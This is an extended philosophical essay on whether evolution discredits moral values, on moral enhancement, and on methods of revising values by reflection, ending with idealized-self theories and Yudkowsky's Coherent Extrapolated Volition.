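Some critics reject the story of tribal warfare that evolutionary conservatives start from. There is little direct evidence for it. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that archaeologists have found no cave paintings of battles, and no human fossils with spear points in them, from the period when morality probably emerged. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argues that real warfare began only with farming. Sterelny thinks people were cooperating before war became common, and that cooperation made war possible.

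Buchanan and Powell still think conflict between groups shaped morality, partly because children everywhere start to favour their own group at around the age of three. Clarke replies that three years is plenty of time to learn this preference. Most small children depend on close relatives, so they learn to expect help from people who look like them. They also hear what adults think of other groups.

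Clarke suggests that morality might have begun with childcare instead. Hunter-gatherer women have a baby every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees, and each child depends on other people for food until about age 15. Mothers needed help from grandmothers, older children and perhaps unrelated members of the group. Caring for several children at once took patience, an ability to work out what a baby wanted, and ways to share food among people with different needs. Raising children this way could have given people a habit of caring for the helpless, who had little to offer in return.

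Clarke claims only that this story fits the evidence about as well as the war story. It wouldn't guarantee concern for everyone, since mothers can be ruthless towards anyone who threatens a child, but it weakens the claim that morality must have started as a weapon against other groups. Buchanan and Powell also argue that their main conclusion doesn't depend on the war story. Early humans might have started out friendly to everyone they met and later learned to exclude outsiders, or started out suspicious and learned to make exceptions. Either way, their descendants would be capable of both including outsiders and excluding them.

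### Changing the biology

If genes and brain chemistry keep some values in place, people might change those values by changing the genes or the chemistry. Even if evolutionary conservatives were right about everyone born so far, technology could make them wrong about people in the future. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) defends using biomedical methods to give people better motives and expects this to become possible in the medium term.

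Persson and Savulescu think research into moral enhancement is urgent because technology has made people far more dangerous without making them much kinder. A small group might soon be able to kill millions with a biological weapon. Buchanan and Powell would rather rely on institutions, and note that the threat of punishment affects behaviour more than any existing drug does. Persson and Savulescu answer that voters have to support such laws, and that people who care little about the distant poor won't vote for expensive ways to help them. They think biomedical methods may turn out to be necessary alongside education, moral reasoning and better institutions.

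The science is still weak. Savulescu and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure. The drug removed an unconscious racial bias on a reaction-time test but didn't change the volunteers' stated views about race. Researchers also had high hopes for the hormone oxytocin after it seemed to make people more trusting in an early experiment. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no overall effect.

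Buchanan and Powell also worry that oxytocin may increase both kindness within a group and hostility towards outsiders. If altruism and hostility evolved together, strengthening one could strengthen the other. Persson and Savulescu reply that conflict may have been necessary for altruism to evolve without being necessary for it to continue. They also want people to combine any drug with reasoning that undermines race and sex as grounds for treating people differently. Their reply is sensible, but it means the most important task here, getting people to care about outsiders, would fall to reasoning.

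John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objects that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong, and argues that much of it should consist of helping people think better. Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that better thinking would not be enough by itself. They also deny that a stronger moral motive makes people unfree, since nobody thinks a naturally kind woman is less free because she could never bring herself to torture someone.

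Faria and colleagues object that any group that made itself universally altruistic before its rivals did would become an easy target. The objection applies to a treatment that made people unable to defend themselves or recognise a cheat, but much less to one that only made them quicker to notice a stranger's pain.

The hardest problem for a worldwide programme to make people less selfish is getting it started. Buchanan and Powell accuse Persson and Savulescu of inconsistency, because people who are too selfish to stop climate change seem unlikely to agree to such a programme. Persson and Savulescu reply that people can want to be better than they are. A woman who thinks she should fly less, but knows she will give in when she sees a cheap ticket, might take a drug now to strengthen her resolve. If she endorsed the result, this would be a reflective revision of her values, even though the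 drug helped cause it.

Persson and Savulescu admit that they can't fully solve this problem, because the people who develop and use moral enhancement will have the same flaws it is supposed to correct. A government that cared only about its own citizens could use the technology to make its soldiers more loyal to one another and more willing to kill foreigners.

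## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value

A debunking argument tries to show that the origin of a belief or value gives a reason to stop trusting it. A woman who learns that her suspicion of foreigners probably evolved to protect her ancestors from raids and disease may trust it less. But natural selection also helps explain why she loves her children, and she is unlikely to think less of that love. If an evolutionary origin were always a reason for distrust, it might discredit people's deepest values all at once.

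### When an origin is evidence of error

The cause of a value can differ from its justification, as with the musician whose interest began with praise. Kahane (2011) illustrates this in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* with a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if this were true, a critic would still have to find something wrong with Marx's reasons.

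Some origins do discredit a belief. Someone who chose a belief by tossing a coin should give it up when she remembers doing so, because the coin had no connection with the truth. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Anyone who found out that his belief came entirely from this pill should stop relying on that belief, even though Napoleon did lose.

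Kahane sets out the general form of a debunking argument:

1. Some cause explains why a person believes something.
2. That cause doesn't track the truth, meaning that it has no tendency to produce true beliefs on the subject.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

The first premise requires a cause that explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for good reasons. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity, because he also had good reasons for the theory. The conclusion is also fairly weak. A man who took the pill no longer has grounds for thinking that Napoleon lost, but that doesn't give him a reason to think that Napoleon won.

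Kahane thinks a belief's origin matters most when we can give no further reasons for it, which makes deep values especially vulnerable. A woman who values her salary can point to what it pays for, whatever first made her want it. She can't defend a deep value by pointing to something else it gets her. If her only reason for thinking suffering is bad is that it seems bad to her, and something unconnected with the truth explains why it seems that way, she may have no other way to defend her belief.

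### Street's dilemma

Realism about value is the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. According to moral realists, slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists can't give a satisfactory account of how such truths relate to human evolution.

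Street starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. Street thinks selection shaped these judgments indirectly, through simpler tendencies such as an urge to protect the young. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and the cubs' mothers mate with those males soon afterwards. Street says that if humans had evolved more like lions, their considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

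A realist might say that selection had nothing to do with truths about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. If selection pushed people towards whatever helped them reproduce, their values would be mostly correct only by an astonishing coincidence.

Realists can avoid the coincidence by saying that selection favoured people who recognised truths about value. Derek Parfit, a leading realist, suggested that humans may have evolved an ability to respond to reasons, much as cheetahs evolved speed. Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis. Noticing a fire or a predator kept people alive. But parents who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, whether or not they were right. Street's explanation also covers tendencies that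 many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse. Selection could have favoured this even if outsiders matter just as much.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking hypothesis fail, but many realists have looked for a different answer to the evolutionary challenge.

Pain is a difficult case for Street because a realist can say that it is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, and that people evolved to notice this. Street replies with the case of patients who say, after taking certain drugs, that they have the same sensation but no longer mind it. If the sensation is still pain, it is hard to see why it would be bad for them. If it is pain only when they mind it, its badness depends on their attitude. But a realist can agree that pain involves minding something and still hold that a sensation a creature hates is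 bad for it, whatever anyone believes. Street wouldn't call this realism, because she counts even an animal's unreflective dislike as an attitude about value. Her argument seems to succeed against a stricter view than some realists need.

### Joyce's version

Street thinks people know a good deal about what is valuable, and she rejects realism because it would imply that they don't. Joyce accepts the sceptical conclusion, but only for morality. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) he argues that science can explain why people have ideas like guilt and fairness, and why they apply them as they do, without supposing that anything really is unfair. Historians can similarly explain why people believed in witches without supposing that witches existed.

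Joyce can't escape scepticism by saying that people's attitudes make moral claims true, because he thinks moral claims are about obligations that bind people whatever they want. He suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction. A man could keep telling himself that he must not steal, without believing it is literally true, because thinking this way helps him behave.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that Joyce's argument requires an explanation of moral beliefs that is complete without any moral truths. If slavery really is wrong and people came to see why, an explanation that leaves this out is incomplete. So a realist has no reason to accept Joyce's premise unless she has already given up realism. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (2013), Joyce says the most promising debunking argument is a modest one that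 tries to shift the burden of proof. His latest book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, also argues that moral intuitions are too untrustworthy to justify moral beliefs. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) replies that Joyce's reasons for distrusting moral intuitions don't stand up to scrutiny.

It is also unclear what an explanation of morality has to explain. Hufendiek (2025) argues in *Questioning origins* that claims about the true origin of morality combine a causal history with ethical assumptions about which abilities make people moral. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about punishing cheats may trace it to war or hunting, while someone who thinks it is mainly about caring for the helpless may trace it to childcare. War or hunting sounds like a more discrediting origin than childcare, but the difference comes partly from what each person decided to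 call morality.

### Third-factor replies

Some realists accept that moral truths had no effect on human evolution, but deny that this makes true moral beliefs a coincidence. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), David Enoch says the real challenge is to explain why people's beliefs about value match the truths about it. Two things can match without either causing the other if something else explains both, as when two clocks show the same time because one person set them.

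Enoch's third factor, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains, is survival. Selection gave people beliefs that helped them to survive, such as the belief that they should feed their children. If survival is generally good, these beliefs would tend to favour things that really are good, although their being good played no part in how people came to hold the beliefs. Erik Wielenberg offers a similar account of rights. He argues that the mental abilities a creature needs to believe it has rights also give it rights, so anyone who believes she has rights would be correct.

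Both accounts start from a claim about value, either that survival is good or that creatures with certain abilities have rights. Street objected when the philosopher David Copp argued in a similar way. Copp thinks moral truths concern the rules a society must have to meet its basic needs, so people who evolved to cooperate would get many of them roughly right. Street replied that Copp had relied on his own evolved intuitions to decide what the moral truths were, so he couldn't use those truths to show that such intuitions are reliable. Similarly, a man who suspects that a pill gave him all his beliefs about Napoleon can't confirm one of them by checking it against another.

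Realists can answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without using it. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a defence of morality that assumes nothing about value. But eyesight still differs from moral judgment, because the best explanation of why human eyes evolved involves real predators and cliffs.

Enoch's account also justifies too much. If treating outsiders badly helped people's ancestors survive, his argument would seem to support that tendency too. He can reply that beliefs match truths only roughly, and that people can correct their mistakes by reasoning. But then people have to use reasoning to decide which evolved tendencies to keep.

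Third-factor replies show that if people's basic values are correct, this need not be a coincidence. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. That seems right for someone who was confident that survival is good, but it does little to reassure someone who has begun to doubt that survival is good.

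### Whether moral reasoning has outgrown its origins

People have trained their brains to do quantum physics, though brains didn't evolve for it. FitzPatrick (2017) argues in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* that people may have done the same with moral reasoning. If someone believes there are infinitely many prime numbers because she followed Euclid's proof, natural selection explains why she has a brain that can follow it, but a good explanation of her belief also has to mention that she saw why the proof works.

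FitzPatrick's moral example is the Taliban's attempt to murder Malala Yousafzai for saying that girls should go to school. People who think this was wrong can say why: it was cruel, and it denied girls important opportunities on arbitrary grounds. If these really are reasons, people could hold the belief partly because they see them. FitzPatrick adds that early humans needed to judge accurately whether a shelter was good or a mushroom was safe to eat, and could later have extended this ability to questions about how to live.

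Darwin wrote that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article answers that bees clever enough to have duties could also ask whether they had good reason to kill anyone. Parfit similarly held that an evolutionary explanation leaves it open whether an attitude is justified. He thought such an explanation only stops people from using universal agreement as evidence for the attitude. Kahane thinks this conclusion is too weak, because some attitudes are supported only by intuition.

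Against the appeal to reasoning, Street argues that people can test some of their values only by relying on other values, so if evolution distorted all of them, the values used in the test are distorted too. FitzPatrick would answer that this assumes what Street needs to prove, that the distortion extends to every value. There is little evidence for so broad a claim. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. Even the incest taboo, which looks like an easy case for them, has proved hard to derive from an evolved aversion.

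But even if evolution doesn't explain a value, reason may not explain it either. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, denies that moral reflection is independent in the way FitzPatrick suggests. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, accepts that evolution may not explain many of the moral judgments people endorse, but says the best historical explanation of them might still leave out moral truths. For example, a historian might explain the spread of abolitionism by printing presses, sermons and speaking tours. FitzPatrick would reply that some readers were persuaded because the sermons gave them good reasons. Historical evidence shows that the arguments influenced people, but not whether the arguments were correct.

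The comparison with mathematics also has limits. Mathematicians from very different cultures accept the same proofs, and engineers soon notice if their arithmetic is wrong. But people who reason carefully about ethics still disagree about which values need no further reason, and there is no obvious practical test that would expose their mistakes. So mathematics shows that people can discover truths that had nothing to do with survival, but not that they have done so in ethics. FitzPatrick claims only that science leaves this possibility open.

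### Values without independent truths

Street's own solution is to give up the idea that truths about value are independent of people's attitudes. On the view she sketches, something is valuable for a person if that person's judgment that it is valuable would survive scrutiny in light of their other values. The ideal result of this scrutiny is reflective equilibrium, in which a person's judgments and principles agree. Natural selection helped supply the values people start with, and what is valuable for them depends on those values, so the overlap between the values they start with and what is valuable for them is no coincidence.

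People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks that outsiders matter less is wrong if he would drop that belief after comparing it with everything else he values. But the belief's evolutionary origin counts against it only if something else he cares about makes that origin important. Kahane points out that debunking arguments normally assume there is an independent truth for people to miss. These arguments have much less force against someone who rejects that assumption.

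A drawback of Street's view is that different starting points could make very different things valuable. If people had evolved like lions, and their approval of infanticide survived all their scrutiny, Street would have to say that they weren't making a mistake. Many realists would find that harder to believe than the coincidence that evolution led people to values that are true independently of what they think.

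Street also imagines two communities that use the word "good" for different things, and says that nothing independent of their attitudes could show which use is better. In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson replies that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, but about different properties. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees, but thinks this leaves the practical problem unsolved. Suppose that people ought to kill one person to save five, but "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" is the other community's counterpart of "ought". Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on. If Clarke-Doane is right, even a proof that a deep value is correct wouldn't settle whether to live by it.

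### Discrediting some values and keeping others

Some philosophers use debunking only against particular moral views. Many people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that people evolved a strong reaction against close-up violence, which is ancient, but not against killing by pulling a switch, which is recent. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. Both conclude that people should discount such reactions, and they think doing so favours utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall.

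Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later used a similar argument against the belief that people have special duties to their families, but they keep the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally. They argue that natural selection is unlikely to have favoured such impartial concern, so the best explanation is that people arrived at the principle by reasoning.

The philosopher Selim Berker objects that evolution contributes little to the trolley argument. Singer needs the premise that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral intuition. Evolved intuitions may also be less crude than Greene suggests. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes a theory that people evolved to work out what would benefit everyone cooperating, because this made others want them as partners. If that is true, some evolved intuitions respond to something many people would call morally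 important.

A larger problem is that the same argument threatens the values Greene and Singer want to keep. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him there is nothing special about his backyard, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Similarly, if the origin of people's concern for their families discredits it, extending that concern to everyone doesn't justify it, and caring about nobody would be just as consistent.

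Caring only about oneself faces the same problem, since selection favoured self-interest too. Utilitarians also need an account of welfare, and the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the easiest to explain by evolution. FitzPatrick adds that impartial concern might have evolved more directly. In small groups, where nearly everyone nearby was a relative or a partner, selection could have favoured sympathy for anyone. Concern for distant strangers would then be the same sympathy in a new setting.

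Singer and de Lazari-Radek could answer that centuries of reflection have uncovered good reasons for impartial concern, whatever its origin. But people who believe in special duties to their families can say the same of those duties. A mother can point out that she brought her child into the world and that the child depends on her. To decide between the two views, people have to compare the reasons for each, which they could have done without the evolutionary explanation.

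### How much confidence to lose

Debunking can't refute a deep value, but it can remove some of the evidence for it. Suppose a woman feels strongly that she owes more to her sister than to a stranger. Leaving the feeling aside, she thinks it is 50% likely that she does. She also thinks she would have the feeling with probability 0.9 if the duty were real and 0.3 if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, her confidence should be:

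(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Then she becomes convinced that selection would have given her the feeling in either case. Both probabilities are now 0.9, and her confidence falls to 0.5, not to zero. If she instead thinks selection only made the feeling more likely, and raises the 0.3 to 0.6, her confidence falls to 0.6. Any other reasons she has, such as a promise to her sister, still count.

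The 50% is the difficult figure to estimate, because she has to judge how likely the duty is without relying on the feeling, and she will probably use her other values to do so. She can do this when she doubts one value at a time, but if she doubted all of them because they all evolved, she would have nothing left to estimate with. The global argument is therefore hard to turn into a reason for changing any particular value.

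The calculation also concerns what she believes, and people can value things without believing them valuable, as Rafael did with football. She might decide she has no special duty to her sister and still love her as much as before.

An evolutionary explanation can still help her reconsider a tendency, because it may suggest where the tendency goes wrong. If hostility to strangers evolved as a defence against raids and disease, she can ask whether the family moving in next door poses any such danger. If not, she has a reason to distrust her hostility towards them. She may also find that her love for her children sometimes makes her unfair to other people's children, but she probably won't find a reason to stop loving her own. Both tendencies may have helped her ancestors to reproduce, but she treats them differently because of her other values.

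## Revising values by reflection, and where it would end

A woman who distrusts her hostility to the new neighbours but not her love for her children is judging some of her values by other values she holds. She can use fairness to criticise her hostility today, and next year use her sympathy for a sacked colleague to criticise her idea of fairness. Callard thinks that making values consistent in this way brings only shallow change. Other philosophers have developed methods for making values consistent that would let a person give up almost anything she now believes. Some have also suggested that her deepest values are the ones she would have if she completed the process.

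### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the best-known method in the 1950s, while writing about logic. People test a rule of inference by the conclusions it leads to, and they test a conclusion by whether it follows from rules they accept. Suppose a man believes that whatever has always happened will go on happening. He has woken up every morning so far, so the rule implies that he will never die. He is much surer that he will die than he is of the rule, so he changes the rule. A gambler who feels certain that black is due after five reds in a row should instead keep the rules of probability and drop his conclusion, because earlier spins don't affect the next one.

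John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts with her considered judgments, those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she changes one or the other, and she continues until they agree. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, suggest that the method is popular because this back and forth comes naturally to many philosophers.

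If she only smooths out inconsistencies in the judgments she started with, she reaches what Rawls called narrow equilibrium. To reach wide equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields like psychology and economics. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, added that these background theories need some support independent of the judgments they are used to defend. For example, someone who thinks people deserve whatever they earn can't defend that view with a theory of human nature she accepts only because she already holds that view.

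Any judgment can be revised on reflection. Rawls treated even the wrongness of religious intolerance as one of his "provisional fixed points". Michael DePaul thinks a person could undergo something like a conversion, for instance after reading Marx or Nietzsche, and reject most of what she first believed. Catherine Elgin is more cautious and gives people's initial commitments some weight simply because they hold them.

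Critics have asked why anyone should trust the result. A man firmly convinced that he ought to kill people at random might bring all his principles into line with that conviction. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that someone can follow it conscientiously and still not be justified in the principles he reaches. Other people can look for where he went wrong. That is a sensible answer, but they will have to rely on their own judgments to do so.

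### The drowning child and the distant stranger

An example that Peter Singer made famous shows how the method works. A woman would wade into a pond and ruin a $300 coat to save a small child from drowning, and she thinks it would be wrong not to. But she feels no duty to give $300 to a charity that protects children abroad from malaria. Then a friend suggests the principle that people ought to prevent a death when they can do so without giving up much. The principle explains her judgment about the pond but conflicts with her judgment about the charity.

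She can restore agreement in several ways, and each has an awkward consequence:

| Adjustment | Case that makes trouble for it |
|---|---|
| Accept a duty to distant strangers | There is always another child to save, so she may have to give until she is nearly poor |
| Deny that she has to save the child in the pond | She would have to think it acceptable to watch him drown |
| Limit the principle to people nearby | A child is drowning abroad, and she can release a lifebelt from her phone for the price of the coat |
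| Limit it to cases where nobody else can help | Ten other adults are standing around the pond doing nothing |
| Limit how much she must give in total | She has reached the limit, and another child falls into the pond |

Almost nobody would take the second option. The third looks attractive, but if she feels she must release the lifebelt, distance can't be what made the difference. The last option fits the way many generous people live, but she may find it hard to walk past the pond the day after she reaches her limit.

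The method has no separate rule for choosing between these. According to an encyclopedia.com article also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, she should revise whatever seems least likely to be correct after careful thought. Facts can help her judge this. If it takes $4,500 to save a life through the charity, then $300 buys about a one-in-fifteen chance of saving someone, while wading in would almost certainly save the child. This gives her a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it wouldn't excuse her from giving $4,500 if she could easily afford it. An evolutionary explanation of why a visible child moves her so strongly might also make her less trusting of her feeling that distance matters.

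Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. In simplified form, the model gives each combination of judgments and principles a score:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the principles explain the person's present judgments, systematicity measures how much they explain with how little, and faithfulness measures how close her judgments are to the ones she started with. The weights a, s and f add up to 1. Here are some invented scores for the woman at the pond:

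| Adjustment | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with equal weights | Total with double weight on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a duty to distant strangers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Limit the principle to people nearby | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

She should start giving to the charity if the weights are equal, but carry on as before if faithfulness counts double. DePaul and Elgin would probably choose different weights. She could try to settle the weights by reflection too, but then she would need a way to weigh the arguments about them.

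Rafael's attitude to football suggests that she could decide she has a duty to distant children and still not care about them any more than before.

### Confronting desires with facts

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, wanted a method that worked directly on desires. He also distrusted reflective equilibrium, because he saw no reason to think a judgment is credible just because somebody is confident in it. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, and sees which of her desires survive. She does this without praise, threats or anyone telling her what she ought to want. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

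*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on Brandt's theory, describes a 20-year-old who badly wants to start smoking. He knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but 60 is too far away to worry him. If he pictured the hospital ward whenever he wanted a cigarette, the desire itself might disappear. Brandt expected this to work on final values too, because he thought people acquire many of them by association. A man who grew up poor may want far more money than he can use, for its own sake, and vivid reminders that he is no longer poor might weaken that desire.

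But almost any learned desire might weaken if a person worked at it long enough. Brandt saw that this could make it irrational to like Christmas carols or to love one's mother. He replied that a desire is irrational only if repeated exposure to the facts *would* diminish it, not if we can merely imagine that it might. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper objects that this is no distinction, since both cases are hypothetical. Her objection seems too harsh, because a sugar lump would dissolve in tea and a spoon wouldn't, even if nobody ever puts either in a cup. In practice, though, hardly anyone has tried repeated exposure to the facts as a treatment, so nobody knows which desires would survive it.

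Allan Gibbard raised a more damaging objection. Someone who vividly pictured what was going on inside her friends' stomachs might lose all wish to have dinner with them. The facts she pictured would be true, but there was nothing wrong with her desire. Brandt's method therefore tests how well a desire survives exposure to certain facts, and a desire could fail that test and still be one of the best things about a person.

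### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A drug addict may want the drug and also wish he didn't. If he takes it, he acts against a wish he regards as more truly his own. Another addict might be happy with his addiction. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on a "wanton", and thought small children and animals are like this.

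This suggests that one simple way to revise values is to bring first-order desires into line with the desires one wants to have. It is less clear why second-order desires should take priority. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions Michael Smith's argument that followers of Hume have no reason to favour second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger. A second-order desire can also be worse than the first-order desire it would replace. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, but he has grown up believing that this is stealing and is ashamed that he can't bring himself to turn Jim in. If he got the desires he wished he had, he would lose his sympathy for Jim.

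Frankfurt later put more emphasis on wholeheartedness, which means having no remaining conflict about what one cares about. Huck isn't wholehearted, so Frankfurt no longer has to side with his shame, but a contented slaveholder may be entirely wholehearted.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought Frankfurt had left out the most important part, which is that people judge some desires to be worthier than others. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Taylor calls this strong evaluation and distinguishes it from weak evaluation, in which people ask only which of their desires they would most like to satisfy. One example is a man who is trying to give up cream cakes. If his only concern is his weight, a pill that let him eat cakes without getting fat would end the conflict. If he thinks it is degrading to be controlled by his appetite, the pill wouldn't help, because he would still be the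 kind of person he doesn't want to be.

This partly answers the question about authority. The unwilling addict not only has a second desire that opposes the first, but also thinks the first is unworthy of him and can at least try to say why. Taylor believed that descriptions of our feelings can be more or less accurate, but that they also help to shape those feelings, so finding the right words can change what a person wants. A man who has been calling his wish to leave his family a need for freedom may one day admit that he is running away. He may then feel differently about leaving, because part of what drew him was the thought of being free.

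Most people get their ideas of what is noble or base from those around them. A gentleman in 1800 who fought a duel because he thought refusing would be cowardly was making what Taylor called a strong evaluation. Taylor thought a person could question even her most basic evaluations, but would have no fixed standard to judge them by.

### What an ideal version of a person would want

All these methods can go wrong if a person stops too early or knows too little. One remedy is to ask about her idealized values, meaning what she would want if she knew everything relevant and made no mistakes. The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two pleasures was the one that people who had experienced both would choose.

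The American philosopher Peter Railton gave the most influential version in 1986. On his definition, something is good for a person if a version of her who had complete and vivid knowledge of her situation, and reasoned without error, would want her actual self to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

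Railton asks what the ideal self would want *for the actual person*, because the two have different needs. In an example from a LessWrong article by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, a fully informed person has no reason to look up when a film starts because she already knows, but she could still advise her ordinary self to look it up.

Even this version can give the wrong answer. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes a man who would rather die than become stupider. His ideal self is a genius with the same desire. If the genius imagines being in the man's actual condition, he imagines a catastrophic mental decline and wants to die, even though the man hasn't declined at all. Chappell discusses ways to repair the definition, such as having the ideal self measure decline from the man's real abilities.

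Railton was defining what is good for a person, but one could also use his definition to identify her deep values, which would be the things her ideal self would want her to want for their own sake. Chappell doubts that the ideal self could have different final values from hers, because Railton gives it only information and skill in choosing means. If Chappell is right, the ideal self adds only better ways of getting what she already wants. When Chappell asked him about this, Railton answered that learning so much might change her ultimate desires. Chappell replies that such a change needs a good reason. If learning everything about snails made people want to count blades of grass, the new desire would reveal a quirk of human psychology, not something they had deeply valued all along.

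David Enoch thinks the approach is unmotivated. It makes sense to check the batteries in a watch, because there is a correct time for the watch to match. But if something is good for a person only because she wants it, there is no correct answer for her desires to match, so it's hard to see why anyone should improve them first. According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, James Griffin thought that desires should conform to what is good and not the other way round. Sobel replies that a person wants an option because of what she thinks it is like, so improving her desire by making her right about that makes it count for more. A company that wants to know which ice cream people like best will have them rinse their mouths between flavours, without believing that one flavour is objectively best.

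This is a good argument for correcting factual mistakes about ice cream. It also applies to Lonnie, who wants to feel better but is wrong about the milk. It gives less support to changes that do more than correct mistakes about the options, such as making a person more consistent or more sympathetic.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed changes of this sort in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which asks what an extremely powerful AI should aim at, given that people's stated wishes are often mistaken. He argues that it should aim at what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agree.

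Yudkowsky's examples concern a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense Yudkowsky cares about, Fred wants box B. In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but actually because he hates him. Fred sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he became more like the person he wishes he were, the hatred would fade and he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes don't include killing Steve.

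Applied to one person, this makes her deep values whatever she would wish for after learning more, thinking better and becoming more like the person she wants to be. It goes further than Railton's definition because it uses her ideals to change her other desires, as Frankfurt might have recommended. Huck is therefore a problem for it, because he wants to be a good slave-catcher. Yudkowsky could reply that Huck would give up this wish if he knew more and had grown up further among better people, and that is probably true. But Huck's deep values would then depend on whether those changes came before or after he became more like the person he wants to be.

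Yudkowsky named three ways a person's extrapolated wishes could be hard to use. Spread means they could turn out in several ways. Muddle means they contradict one another. Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. If her distant future self valued cheesecake enormously for reasons she couldn't understand, Yudkowsky wouldn't fill her life with cheesecake, though he might stop her from destroying any. He wanted the AI to require much more agreement for "do this" than for "don't do that".

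According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and one of its main problems is that human values may not converge.

### Why anyone should obey an ideal self

In a 1994 paper, Sobel himself argued against the idea of a fully informed self. One of his objections, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarise it, is that a person's ideal self at 20 might give different advice from her ideal self at 60, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

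Another problem is how anyone could become fully informed. To judge what it is like to be a nun, a person may need to have lived as one, but years in a convent might leave her unable to see a gambler's life as a gambler does. Perhaps she could live every possible life, forgetting each one before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a convent alongside thousands of other lives is very different from knowing only the convent, and having all those memories at once might drive her mad. She might also decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, as a brilliant person might prefer death to surviving with severe brain damage.

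Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single ideal self with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of the person would develop along different paths, then vote and bargain. This deals with the disagreement and avoids the amnesia. But no member of the parliament would have lived more than a few of the lives in question, and somebody has to decide which versions to include. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think a rough answer may still help someone learn about her values, even if it is too rough to define them.

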